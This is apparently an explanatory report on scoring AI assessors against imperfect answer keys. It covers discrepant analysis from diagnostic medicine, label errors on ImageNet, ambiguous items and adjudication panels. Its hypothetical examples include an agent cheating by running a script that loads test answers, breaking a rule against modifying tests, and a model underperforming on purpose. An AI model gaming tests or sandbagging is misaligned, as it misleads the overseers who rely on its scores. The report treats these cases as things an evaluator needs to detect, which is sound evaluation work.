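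The recheck does give the right *difference* in accuracy between the assessor and the labelers. When they agree on a yes/no item, they are both right or both wrong, so only disputes can make one more accurate than the other. Here each side was right on 60 disputes, which correctly shows that they are equally accurate. The *AI Security Leaderboard* review supported the AI evaluator in 18 of 84 disputes. If the reviewers were right, the human labelers were correct on 48 more responses than the evaluator, but the review cannot show how accurate either of them was.

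### Discrepant analysis in medicine

Diagnostic medicine calls this procedure discrepant analysis, or discrepant resolution. Laboratories had used it since at least 1984, according to *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test* (Alonzo and Pepe, 1998). They faced a problem much like scoring an AI assessor that may be better than its labelers. Cell culture, then the reference test for chlamydia, almost never detects an infection that isn't there, but it misses some real ones. Newer tests can detect these missed infections, but each such detection counts as a false positive when culture is the key. Laboratories therefore ran a third test on the specimens on which the two tests disagreed, and recalculated the new test's sensitivity and specificity.

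Hadgu raised the first objections in 1996. By 1998 Hadgu, Miller, and Lipman and Astles had shown that the recalculated figures are too high even when the third test is perfect. Alonzo and Pepe also object that the standard depends on the test under evaluation, because a specimen gets a third test only if the new test disagreed with culture.

Alonzo and Pepe illustrate the problem with real data on 324 specimens from clinics in China and Taiwan. Against culture alone, the new test had a sensitivity of 20/23, or 87%. Using a DNA test to resolve the 10 disagreements between culture and the new test raised this to 24/26, or 92%. Alonzo and Pepe then counted a specimen as infected if either culture or the DNA test was positive, regardless of the new test's result. This required DNA results for the 294 specimens that were negative on both original tests, 2 of which turned out to be positive. Sensitivity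 fell to 24/29, or 83%. The combined standard is also imperfect, but it doesn't depend on the results of the test being evaluated.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates diagnostic tests, advises against the practice. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) calls it "just a more complicated wrong solution". In its example of 220 patients, a new test agrees with an imperfect comparison test on 95.9%. Settling the 9 disagreements with a perfect third test raises this to 99.5%, but the new test's true accuracy is 96.4%, because both tests were wrong on 7 of the patients they agreed about. The FDA also points out that settling disagreements by coin flip would improve agreement. In the example of 1,000 items, coin flips would settle about 60 of the 120 disputes in the assessor's favor and produce the same 94% as a perfect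 recheck, so a higher score is not evidence that the recheck was accurate.

The practice has had defenders. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, accept that the recalculated figures are always higher than the original ones, but note that the original ones are usually too low. Either can be closer to the truth. Hawkins and colleagues work through an invented set of 3,000 specimens, and its sensitivity figures can be set beside those from the FDA's example:

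| Sensitivity of the new test | Against the imperfect key | After rechecking disputes only | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA example | 90.9% | 97.8% | 86.3% |
| Hawkins and colleagues | 90.0% | 98.6% | 95.6% |

Rechecking the disputes makes the estimate worse in the FDA's example and better in the other example. For overall accuracy, the original score is off by 2*c* − *e* and the recalculated score by *c*, so rechecking the disputes brings the score closer to the truth only if fewer than a third of the key's errors are shared. If errors are independent, this is true of any assessor that is right more than two-thirds of the time. In the example of 1,000 items, the assessor shares 40% of the key's errors, so the original 88% is closer to the true 90% than the recalculated 94%. An evaluator who has rechecked only the disputes does not know how many errors are shared.

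Green and colleagues gave a more limited defense in *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* (1998), which considers new tests that may be more sensitive than the reference test. They found that the bias in specificity was small and generally smaller than the bias from using culture alone, but that sensitivity estimates were less reliable. They also showed that an imperfect third test can make the bias larger, and Alonzo and Pepe were particularly worried about a third test that makes the same kinds of errors as the new one. Using a closely related model to settle disagreements between an AI assessor and the answer key would carry the same risk.

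If a perfect third test settles every case where two tests disagree, those cases are enough to calculate the difference in overall accuracy between the two tests on the same patients. The new test was right in 8 of the disputed cases and the comparison test in 1, so the new test is more accurate by 7/220, or 3.2 percentage points. The FDA therefore goes slightly too far when it accepts that a perfect third test can show which test is right more often but says that nobody can quantify how much more. Its objection does hold for sensitivity. The new test correctly identified 4 more patients with the condition than the comparison test did, but calculating the difference in sensitivity requires the total number of patients with the condition, including those that both tests missed.

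*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 209 articles and concluded that discrepant analysis is typically not recommended because its estimates are biased. Some researchers still use it. *Clinical Performance of the Xpert® CT/NG Test* (2022) reports a sensitivity of 100% for chlamydia in urine after DNA sequencing settled the disputed results. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* (2023) handles disputed results better, reporting the findings of further tests on those specimens without changing the performance figures.

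### Adding a sample of the agreed items

The evaluator can fix the problem by also rechecking some items on which the assessor and the key agree. The FDA accepts this design when the recheck uses a proper reference standard, and Hawkins and colleagues worked out the statistics for it.

In the example of 1,000 items, the evaluator rechecks all 120 disputes and a random 220 of the 880 agreed items, or 340 items in total. The 220 should contain about 10 errors. Since they are a quarter of the agreed items, the estimate for all 880 is 4 × 10 = 40 shared errors. The assessor also made 60 errors alone, which brings its total to 100 and its estimated accuracy to 90%. The labelers made 60 errors alone too, so the key's estimated error rate is 10%.

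The uncertainty comes entirely from the agreed items, because the evaluator has checked every dispute. The sample's error rate is 10/220, or 4.5%, so the standard error of the estimated number of shared errors is

880 × √(0.045 × 0.955/220) × √(1 − 220/880) ≈ 10.7

The last factor adjusts for the sample already covering a quarter of the agreed items. The 95% interval is therefore about 40 ± 21 shared errors, which puts the assessor's true accuracy between 87.9% and 92.1%. This excludes the 94% that came from rechecking only the disputes. The interval applies to these 1,000 items. For a larger supply of similar items, it widens to about 87.2% to 92.8%, because chance also affected which 1,000 were picked. The approximation is tolerable with 10 errors in the sample, but with only two or three the evaluator should use an exact binomial interval.

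A random recheck of 340 items gave an interval of 2.6 points either way, so this design is somewhat more precise for the same work. Its advantage is much larger when comparing the assessor with the labelers. The random sample leaves an uncertainty of about 3 points in the difference between them, while a perfect recheck of every dispute leaves none for these items. In their example, Hawkins and colleagues rechecked 200 specimens from each of the four combinations of results and estimated sensitivity to within 1.4 points. Reaching that precision with a random sample would have taken about 1,450 rechecks instead of 800.

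Rare behavior remains difficult, because a small error rate among thousands of agreed negatives can mean many missed cases. Alonzo and Pepe calculated that if 9 rather than 2 of the 294 agreed negatives in their data had been positive, sensitivity would have fallen from 83% to 67%, while specificity would hardly have changed.

The same thing happens with 10,000 transcripts of which 100 are truly bad. Suppose an evaluator rechecks every transcript that the labelers or a perfect assessor flagged, plus a random 200 of the 9,801 that both passed, and finds no missed cases among the 200. When a random sample of *n* items contains no errors, a standard approximation puts the upper limit on the error rate at 3/*n*, which is 1.5% here. At that rate, 147 of the 9,801 transcripts would be missed cases, so the evaluator can conclude only that the assessor's sensitivity is at least 100/247, or 40%. To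 raise this lower limit to 90%, the evaluator would have to recheck more than 2,000 of the transcripts that both passed and find no missed cases.

An evaluator can reduce the work by dividing the agreed negatives into groups and rechecking a larger share of the groups where a miss is more likely, such as transcripts that the assessor scored as fairly suspicious or that a different model flagged. Every group needs its own random sample, including the groups that look safe. As before, the evaluator multiplies the number of items in each group by the error rate in its sample, then adds up the results.

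### Rechecking what models flag

Researchers often use models to find likely errors in a key and have people check only those items. *Pervasive Label Errors*, the 2021 audit of ten test sets by Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, used an algorithm to flag labels that were unlikely given a trained model's predictions, and people then checked the flagged labels. This approach finds many errors with few rechecks, but it gives only a lower bound on their number.

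Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, applied the idea to language models. They took 160 items from each of four datasets on factual consistency, meaning whether a source supports a text. Four models (GPT-4, PaLM 2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B) each judged every item under four different prompts. Nahum and colleagues averaged the models' probabilities, took the more likely answer as the verdict and used its probability as a measure of confidence.

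Two experts who co-wrote the paper rechecked the items where this combined verdict differed from the key. They worked separately on shuffled items, without seeing the original label or the models' answer, and then discussed their disagreements. They agreed on 75.7% of items before the discussion and 93.2% after.

| Dataset | Task | Models disagreed with key | Key wrong | Share of disputes in which the models were right |
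|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | Summarization | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC | Fact verification | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS | Paraphrasing | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

The last column follows from the two before it. These rates imply 182 disputes, with the models right in 84 and the key right in 98. (The paper's figures for agreement between the experts cover 222 items, which doesn't quite match this total.) The models were therefore much more accurate than their original scores suggested, but slightly less accurate than the key overall, and they beat it only on BEGIN.

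The models' confidence helped identify errors in the key. When the models gave their answer a probability above 95%, the experts found the original label wrong in more than two-thirds of cases. At lower confidence, the models were right less often, though the experts still found some errors in the key. Nahum and colleagues saw a similar trend on SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries rated from 1 to 5. There, they treated crowd workers' ratings as the key and experts' ratings as the better standard.

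Nahum and colleagues then scored nine models against both the original and the corrected key. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83% and PaLM 2's from 71% to 81%. Two smaller models, which they had trained on other items from the same datasets, did not improve. One stayed at 87%. The other, DeBERTa-v3, fell from 76% to 73% and dropped from second to eighth in the paper's ranking by AUC. Perhaps it had learned some of the labelers' mistakes, which the original key counted as correct.

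The corrected key has the same flaw as discrepant analysis, because it keeps the original label wherever the models agreed with it. Nobody rechecked about 458 of the 640 labels, and every correction moved the key toward the models' combined verdict. If the experts were right, the error rates of 6% to 21% are minimums for these samples, and the combined verdict's accuracy is at most about 85% by these counts. Nobody knows how far the true figures are from these limits. If 4.5% of the agreed labels were wrong, as in the invented example, the key's overall error rate would be about 16% instead of 13%, and the combined verdict's accuracy would be about 81%.

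The ranking also depends on this choice. Rechecking disputes gives the right score difference only between the two judges who disagreed, here the labelers and the combined verdict. If both are wrong on an item and a third judge is right, the corrected key still marks the third judge as wrong. Some of DeBERTa-v3's fall could come from such items. Most of the rise in the large models' scores is probably real, though, because the experts confirmed 84 errors without seeing either answer.

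Nahum and colleagues also tried removing or reversing training labels that the models confidently rejected. This improved the smaller models by up to 4%, while doing the same to random labels did not help. This is further evidence that many of the rejected labels were wrong, though the test again used the corrected key, which favors the models' answers.

The reliability of a recheck also depends on who does it. Nahum and colleagues hired crowd workers with minimal qualifications to label 400 of the items, and the workers agreed with one another barely more than they would have by chance, with a kappa of 0.07. If these workers had settled the disputes, their decisions would have been close to random, and the models' scores would still have gone up.

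The models in this study date from 2023 and 2024, so its accuracy and confidence figures are a poor guide to the assessors of late 2026. A stronger model should be right in a larger share of its disagreements with the same key. But checking only those disagreements would still miss every error the model shares with the labelers.

### Why hard items have so many wrong labels

Benchmark builders often keep only the items that current models get wrong, assuming these are the hard ones. But a model is also marked wrong when its answer is right and the key is wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured how often this happens on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition dataset. People have relabeled its 50,000 validation images twice, in projects called ReaL and ReImageNet. About 11.1% of the original labels are wrong according to ReImageNet. Guo tested 103 image classifiers, including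 66 trained on ImageNet labels. For 1,892 images, all 66 gave an answer that didn't match the original label. Of those images with a clear verdict from ReImageNet, 61% were mislabeled.

Let *π* be the share of wrong labels among all images, *f* the share of images that the classifiers miss, and *c* the share of *wrongly labeled* images that they miss (a different *c* from the one above). The share of wrong labels among the missed images is then

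*θ* = *πc*/*f*

Selecting missed images concentrates errors whenever *c* is larger than *f*. It usually is, because a classifier that recognizes what is in a wrongly labeled image will "miss" it, and will do so every time. A correctly labeled image drops out as soon as one classifier gets it right. Rearranging the formula gives the share of all wrong labels that each selection catches:

| Images selected | Share of all images | Share with a wrong label | Share of all wrong labels caught |
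|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 11.1% | 100% |
| Missed by one standard classifier | about 25% | 28% | about 63% |
| Missed by four models chosen for another benchmark | 10.8% | 41.4% | about 40% |
| Missed by all 66 classifiers | 3.8% | 61% | about 21% |

The key's label matched none of the 66 classifiers' answers for about a fifth of the wrongly labeled images, but for fewer than one in fifty of the correctly labeled ones. An auditor looking for errors to fix should start with the images where no classifier matched the key. These images alone can't be used to estimate the error rate, because 61% of them are wrongly labeled, compared with 11.1% of all images. They also leave out about four-fifths of the wrong labels, because at least one classifier gave the same wrong answer as the key on each of those images.

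Of the images that all 66 classifiers missed, another 26% had a correct label but showed several labeled objects, so a classifier could fail by naming a different one. Only 11% were correctly labeled images of a single object, which are the hard images a benchmark builder wants. These figures depend on ReImageNet's labels, and ReImageNet and ReaL agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images. By ReaL's labels, 15.7% of all original labels are wrong, as are 69% of the labels on images that all 66 classifiers missed.

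Wrong labels can be even more concentrated when the models are very accurate. In CIFAR-10, a set of small images, only 0.8% of the test labels differ from the most common human answer. Guo's strictest selections with one group of classifiers left 13 to 36 images, and about half of those had a wrong label. Guo suggests that these classifiers rarely misclassify a correctly labeled image, so wrong labels account for a large share of their apparent errors.

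Human checking after the selection can undo the effect. ImageNet-A consists of images that a classifier got wrong and that annotators then picked as clear pictures of single objects. One person labeled a sample of it for Guo without seeing any model's answers, and disagreed with the key on 10% of the images that could be decided, no more than in ImageNet as a whole. On another sample from ImageNet-A, two AI judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, both called only 4% of the images mislabeled. Among the ImageNet-A images that the person had labeled, the judges caught 7% of the errors, compared with 47% on random ImageNet images and 68% on images selected because classifiers got them wrong. The share of items that models flag is therefore a poor estimate of the key's error rate, and a correction worked out on one set of items may fail on another.

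Guo also repaired the key in two ways, and one raised the score much more than the other. ImageNet-Hard is a benchmark of images that one model could not classify in any of 324 crops, and about half of them come from ImageNet. Of the ImageNet images with a clear verdict, 32% have no correct answer in the benchmark's key. When Guo added ReImageNet's answers and kept the old ones, the best model's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. Adding answers can only raise a score, because an answer that matches a wrong label still counts as correct. When Guo accepted only the classes that people had found in the image, and dropped images that contained none, the same model's accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.3%. The model gained credit for 26% of its former errors but lost credit for 13% of its former successes, where it had matched labels for objects that weren't in the picture.

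## Questions on which competent labelers disagree

The calculations so far assumed that every item has one right answer, but some have several, such as the ImageNet pictures that show more than one object. Labelers can disagree because an item has several defensible answers or because a labeler made a mistake. An evaluator should remove mistakes from the key but keep every defensible answer. A majority vote discards the minority answer in both cases.

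### Telling error from ambiguity

Asking the same people twice can help separate error from ambiguity. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) had four labelers decide whether a short text makes a statement true, false or neither. For each of 500 items, the labelers gave every answer they thought applied, with a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, they reviewed all 1,933 answers, including their own, without names attached, and marked whether each reason made sense. The study counted an answer to an item as an error if none of the labelers who had given it marked their own reason as making sense.

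In one item, labelers judged the statement that newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5 against a text that puts the price as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece. Two labelers answered "neither" because the text gives no maximum. One answered "true" and one "false", and both later rejected their own answers. Two of the other labelers accepted the reason for "false" even though the labeler who wrote it no longer did.

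The labelers withdrew 11% of their answers. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure like kappa that works for any number of labelers, was 0.35 at first. It rose to 0.50 for answers that the labelers who gave them still accepted, and to 0.69 for those that at least two of the other three labelers accepted. The labelers still stood by an average of 1.5 different answers per item, down from about 1.8, so some ambiguity remained. Withdrawals and disagreement were probably more common than in an ordinary test set, because the items came from a collection chosen for earlier disagreement.

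The labelers saw each other's reasons before reviewing their own answers, so some may have changed their minds because a colleague persuaded them, not because they noticed a slip. An evaluator can avoid this by asking for a fresh answer before showing the other labelers' reasons. Asking again also misses consistent mistakes, since a labeler who misunderstands a rule will probably give the same wrong answer both times. The two rounds took each labeler about 41 hours, or 5 minutes per item, and long agent transcripts would take far longer. Most evaluators would have time to do this only for a sample of the items on which labelers disagree.

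Labelers sometimes disagree because the instructions are unclear. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend a small pilot to find out whether clearer instructions would resolve the disagreement or whether the task depends on personal judgment. They expect a single true answer for things that anyone can observe, such as how often a name occurs in a document, but not for questions that labelers must answer from their own experience and beliefs, such as whether a remark is sexist. Some tasks, such as saying what a picture shows, fall in between because instructions can define them well but still leave some reasonable disagreement.

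Suppose an agent is told not to "modify the tests", it adds a new test file, and the labelers disagree about whether it broke the rule. If they all agree that it didn't once the rule is reworded as "don't change or delete existing tests", the original wording caused the disagreement. The assessor needs the new wording too, or its score will depend partly on whether it guesses which reading the evaluator chose.

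Stricter rules can also lead labelers to agree on answers to the wrong question. Kraus and Kroll retell how researchers at UCLA classified television programs by violence and worked hard to get their labelers to agree. The resulting classification put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

An evaluator can sort contested items by what happens on re-asking:

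| Result | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A labeler withdraws an answer | Slip or misreading | Remove that answer |
| Labelers agree once the instructions are clearer | Vague instructions | Relabel, and give the assessor the new wording |
| Labelers agree once they see more of the record | Missing information | Relabel from the fuller record |
| Labelers keep different answers but accept each other's as defensible | Ambiguity | Keep all the accepted answers |
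| Labelers keep different answers and reject each other's | Dispute over facts or values | Send factual disputes to an adjudication panel |

### What a majority vote does to a 60/40 item

Suppose 60% of competent labelers would call a response unsafe, 40% would call it safe, and each must give one answer. If a very large group of them votes, the majority answer, "unsafe", goes in the key. On items like this, another competent labeler would agree with the key 60% of the time, and a coin toss would agree 50% of the time. An assessor that always gives the majority answer would score 100%, while one that always gives the other defensible answer would score 0%.

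Most keys come from only a few labelers. With three labelers, the majority votes "unsafe" 65% of the time, and two separate groups of three would produce different keys for 46% of such items. A competent labeler would agree with a three-person key only 53% of the time. The earlier penalty formula can't correct for this disagreement because it requires each item to have a single right answer.

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*, argue that experts can score high only where the key is nearly certain. If each expert gives the majority answer with probability *p*, an expert's expected accuracy is also *p*. The chance that an expert gets at least 80 of 100 items right is less than 1 in 60,000 when *p* is 0.6 and 99% when *p* is 0.9.

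Elangovan and colleagues compared radiologists with AI models on 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists had labeled each X-ray for 12 findings, and the majority answer was the key. Three other radiologists averaged 95% accuracy where all five labelers agreed and 63% where the five split three to two. Including the split cases also hid a large difference between the radiologists and the AI models. For an enlarged heart, the overall F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 0.68 for the radiologists and 0.66 for Google's Gemini 3, but the gap was 0.35 where all five labelers agreed. The researchers recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement, especially when the overall score is below 80%.

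This is good advice, but the limit applies only to experts who answer independently and follow the majority as often as their colleagues do. An assessor that has learned to predict the majority can score well above 60% on 60/40 items without being better at reading X-rays. A score on items where all labelers agree can't show that an assessor is *better* than them.

### Response sets

A forced choice also hides which other answers the labeler would have accepted. A response set records every answer that a labeler considers reasonable. Suppose people rate 100 comments as toxic or not toxic. For 60 comments, only one answer is reasonable. For the other 40, people consider both answers reasonable but pick "not toxic" if they have to choose. Assessor A gives the same response sets as people for all 100 comments, but picks "toxic" for the 40 ambiguous ones when forced to choose. Assessor B gets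 10 of the clear comments wrong and treats "not toxic" as the only reasonable answer for the 40. The usual method, scoring against a key of forced choices, gives A 60% and B 90%. It ranks B higher even though A is the better assessor, since A's response sets match people's on all 100 comments and B's match on only 50.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, looked for this effect in nine commercial language models and 11 rating tasks, covering qualities such as toxicity, factual consistency and fluency. Each model rated items under two prompts, one asking for the best option (a forced choice) and the other for every option that could reasonably apply (a response set). The researchers then chose assessors by various measures of agreement with people and checked how well they filtered content or estimated how common a quality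 was. Assessors chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by response sets.

In one task, models judged whether summaries were fluent. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one measure of the distance between human and model answers, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate. The models settled doubtful cases differently. When a model chose "not fluent", the chance that it would also accept "fluent" ranged from 10% to 53%, depending on the model.

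The datasets contained only people's forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often a person who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. They tried a range of values based on the models' behavior. Their results show that the usual method can select a bad assessor, but not how often this happens with real labelers.

Their first recommendation is to remove the ambiguity where possible, for example by adding a clearly defined "maybe" option. Otherwise, evaluators should collect response sets. If a forced-choice key already exists, labelers can give both a forced choice and a response set for each item in a small sample, and the evaluator can use that sample to estimate response sets for the rest. In the experiments, this worked almost as well as having all the response sets.

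### A key that is a distribution

*Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) replaced the single answer in the key with a distribution over possible answers. It scored AI systems that identify skin conditions from images against doctors' ranked lists of possible conditions. Some of the uncertainty in such a key comes from the labeling, and more or better labelers can reduce it. The rest comes from the lack of information in the image, and neither more labelers nor adjudication will remove it.

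In a simplified case, two of three doctors diagnose eczema and the third diagnoses psoriasis. A majority vote records eczema and ignores the doubt. The method instead draws at random many ways opinion might be divided among all doctors, given these three answers. If every division was equally likely beforehand, eczema leads in 69% of the draws, so an assessor that answers "eczema" gets 0.69 of a mark. If 20 of 30 doctors say eczema, the figure rises to 96%. We can then be nearly sure that eczema is the more popular diagnosis, even though a third of the doctors asked disagree with it.

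For the skin images, Stutz and colleagues found that much of the dataset was uncertain and that scoring against the usual answer key severely overestimated the systems' performance. Because the doctors' reliability is hard to estimate, they tried different assumptions about it, and the results changed by several percentage points, which was enough to affect the choice of system. They measured the overestimate against their own adjusted score, not confirmed diagnoses, so it doesn't show how often the systems identified the patient's actual condition.

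### Where safety labels are contested

Some safety criteria seem to produce much more disagreement than others. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six AI assessors yes/no questions about a chatbot's responses to two sets of queries. One set had 300 queries about automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, and the other had 56 about more overt harms such as violence, self-harm and crime. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha between the assessors for the English responses.

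| Question | Advice and automated decisions | Violence and other overt harms |
|---|---|---|
| Did the chatbot refuse? | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Is the response helpful? | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Is the response safe? | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| Does it explain its decision? | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Does it give warnings? | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.19 | 0.03 |

The assessors agreed 74% of the time on whether the advice was safe, which is no more often than chance would predict. Unlike the others, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of these responses unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all. That disagreement is about what "safe" means, but others look like errors. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated one response unsafe in Hindi because it lacked warnings, but rated the English original safe even though it lacked them too.

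Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no human labels, and these six models may disagree where competent people would agree. Low agreement between AI assessors is a reason to test a question on human labelers, but it doesn't prove that the question is ambiguous.

### Does human judgment define the right answer?

Some labelers will understand the question, have all the relevant information and still disagree about whether a response is acceptable. Whether an assessor can be right when the labelers are wrong depends on what makes an answer right.

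On one view, the judgments of a suitable group of people set the standard. Kraus and Kroll argue that when users need to agree with a system's decisions, as in detecting toxic language, evaluators should score the system against those users' judgments. If a remark is offensive because the relevant people find it offensive, an assessor that disagrees with them is wrong by definition, and no assessor can be more accurate than the group. An assessor can still be more accurate than an individual labeler, or even than a key based on three labelers. Three people are a small sample, so an assessor that predicts the whole group's view will sometimes be right when they are wrong. Evaluators also need to justify their choice of group, because a majority vote can override the judgments of the people a remark insults.

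On the other view, there is a fact that people can miss even if they all agree. This is plainly true when the question is whether a piece of code contains a security hole. Moral realists believe it is also true of moral questions. They can point out that many societies accepted slavery, and that this did not make it right. If they are right, an assessor could in principle recognize a wrong that all its labelers overlook, but it would be difficult to show that it had. A programmer can demonstrate a security hole by exploiting it, but the evidence for a moral claim is usually an argument that people must then judge.

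A compromise is to define the right answer as what the group would conclude with full information and time to think. Under this definition, people's first answers can be wrong, and an assessor might predict their considered view better than those answers do. The gap between first answers and considered views may be large, since labelers in the study by Weber-Genzel and colleagues withdrew one answer in nine when they looked again.

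Evaluators can usually avoid this philosophical dispute by looking at the particular question. Whether an agent opened the test answers is a matter of fact. Whether dangerous instructions would work and whether a model underperformed on purpose are also matters of fact, though a transcript may not settle them. The judgment of the people affected is a reasonable standard for whether a response is insulting or culturally insensitive. Whether a response breaks a developer's policy depends on the policy. Its authors can rule on unclear cases, but labelers can still misapply it.

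The question "Is this response safe?" often mixes facts and values. In the study of AI assessors, the chatbot sometimes predicted a person's credit score without warning that the prediction might be wrong. How often such predictions are wrong and what harm follows are factual questions, but how much of that harm is acceptable is a question of values. An evaluator should ask the factual and value questions separately, and claim that an assessor is better than people only on the factual ones.

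### Scoring ambiguous items

The simplest option is to exclude ambiguous items and report how many there were. The evaluator should identify them using only the labelers' responses, before seeing the assessor's answers. Excluding every item on which labelers disagreed would be excessive, because it would also remove many labeler errors that a better assessor could correct.

Another option is to accept any answer that enough labelers consider defensible, with the threshold fixed in advance. This works well when there are many possible answers. On a yes/no item, accepting both answers gives every assessor the mark, which raises all the scores without separating better assessors from worse ones. It is better to ask the assessor for its own response set, meaning every answer it considers defensible, and compare that with the labelers' sets. The assessor then loses marks for missing an ambiguity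 or for answering "both" when only one answer is defensible.

When a group's judgment is the standard, the evaluator can score the assessor against the distribution of the group's answers. The table compares two ways to do this for the 60/40 item. Partial credit multiplies the share of labelers who chose each answer by the probability the assessor gave that answer, then adds up the results. Squared error adds up the squared differences between these shares and probabilities, so lower is better.

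| Assessor's probability of "unsafe" | Partial credit | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| 60% | 0.52 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 0% | 0.40 | 0.72 |

Partial credit rewards the assessor for being certain of the majority answer, even though the labelers are divided. Squared error is lowest when the assessor reports the actual split, so it is the better choice here. But it needs many labelers, because the 95% interval for a 60% share is about 30 percentage points either way with 10 labelers and still about 10 points with 100.

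The distribution of labelers' answers is the wrong standard for a factual question that some labelers get wrong. Suppose an agent cheats by using a script that loads the test answers, and 60% of labelers miss the script and mark the run as clean. An assessor that finds the script and is certain the agent cheated gets a squared error of 0.72, summed over both answers, while one that gives cheating a probability of 40% gets an error of zero.

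## Using an adjudication panel to build a better key

The rechecking calculations assumed that the recheck is always right. The usual way to get close to that is an adjudication panel, in which several qualified people re-judge items under a fixed procedure. As with any recheck, the panel should get the disputed items plus a random sample of the agreed ones.

Medical researchers use panels for conditions that no single test can diagnose conclusively, such as dementia and heart failure. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 such studies and found little evidence about which panel procedure is best. Of these studies, 83% left out details that another team would need to repeat the procedure, and only 36% reported how the panel handled disagreements.

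### Who sits, and how many

Panel members should be better than the original labelers at the kinds of judgments the labelers probably got wrong. A panel reviewing agent transcripts might need someone who knows the programming language and someone who knows how the task is scored. People who built the assessor or wrote the original key have a stake in the result and should not serve on the panel. Bertens and colleagues recommend that the same members judge every case or, if that is impossible, that one member or specialty is always present.

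Expertise can greatly change the verdicts. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), ordinary annotators looking for errors in AI-generated medical text mostly found none, while medical experts and professional fact checkers mostly found some. The groups judged different subsets of the text, so the gap doesn't measure how many errors the annotators missed. Agreement between experts who judged the same passages was also low, and the paper advises against treating their verdicts as final.

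Most medical panels are small. Of the 63 studies that gave a number, 29 used two members and 18 used three. Suppose each of three members is right on 90% of yes/no items and their errors are independent. All three are right on 0.9³ = 72.9% of items, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 24.3%, so the majority is right on 97.2%. With five such members, the majority is right on 99.1%.

Now suppose that every member gets the same 5% of items wrong, perhaps because the agent's final summary is false and the file that contradicts it is missing from the transcript. A member who is still right on 90% of all items must be right on 94.7% of the others.

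| Members | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, 5% of items mislead everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 94.2% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 94.9% |
| 7 | 99.7% | 95.0% |

Without the missing files, no panel of any size gets past 95%. Adding two members to a panel of three gains less than a percentage point, but giving the panel those files could gain much more. If the files made four-fifths of the misleading items no harder than the rest, a panel of three would reach 98.2%. Larger panels do worse on items that mislead most people. If each member has a 40% chance of being right, a majority vote of three is right 35% of the time and a majority vote of five 32%.

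A member with different expertise can also help with misleading items, because that person may not be misled. But in a simple vote, the others can outvote the one member who understands the problem.

### What the members see

The panel should therefore get more evidence than the labelers had. For an agent transcript, this could include the full file changes, the command logs, the agent's written reasoning and the result of rerunning the code. In medicine, the extra evidence is often follow-up, meaning what later happened to the patient. Panels had follow-up information in 21 of the 79 studies that described their evidence.

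More evidence does not always produce more agreement. In *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies*, Handels, Wolfs and colleagues (2014) had three experts answer three questions about each of 11 memory-clinic patients, first from the initial examination and then with two years of follow-up. With the follow-up, the experts' average confidence rose from 76% to 85%, but all three gave the same answer only 52% of the time, down from 70%. With only 11 patients, that drop could be due to chance. One of the questions also changed, from how the patient would probably develop to how the patient had developed.

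Each member should record an answer before seeing anyone else's. Otherwise the first person to speak can influence the rest, and nobody can calculate how often the members would have agreed on their own. Of the 81 studies in the review, 24 reported that members judged alone first, 11 reported that they judged together from the start, and 46 did not report which.

Panel members also shouldn't know which answer came from the assessor, and the simplest way to ensure this is to show them neither earlier answer. Medical researchers call the danger incorporation bias. If a new test's result helps decide the diagnosis, the test will look more accurate than it is when researchers score it against that diagnosis. Even so, in 21 of the 53 studies that addressed the point, the panel saw all the available results.

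If panel members know that every item is a dispute and that the assessor tends to raise too many flags, they can guess which answer is the assessor's, so the evaluator should mix in items on which the assessor and the key agree. Dubois and colleagues also recommend using a random order and not telling members what result the researchers expect.

Hiding the assessor's output can deprive the panel of a useful clue, such as the line number of a hidden script. Bertens and colleagues suggest staged unblinding, in which the panel records a verdict without the result of the test under study and then judges again with it. The evaluator can then count how many verdicts changed. (Reading the assessor's full argument has its own effects, which a later section covers.)

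### Voting compared with discussion

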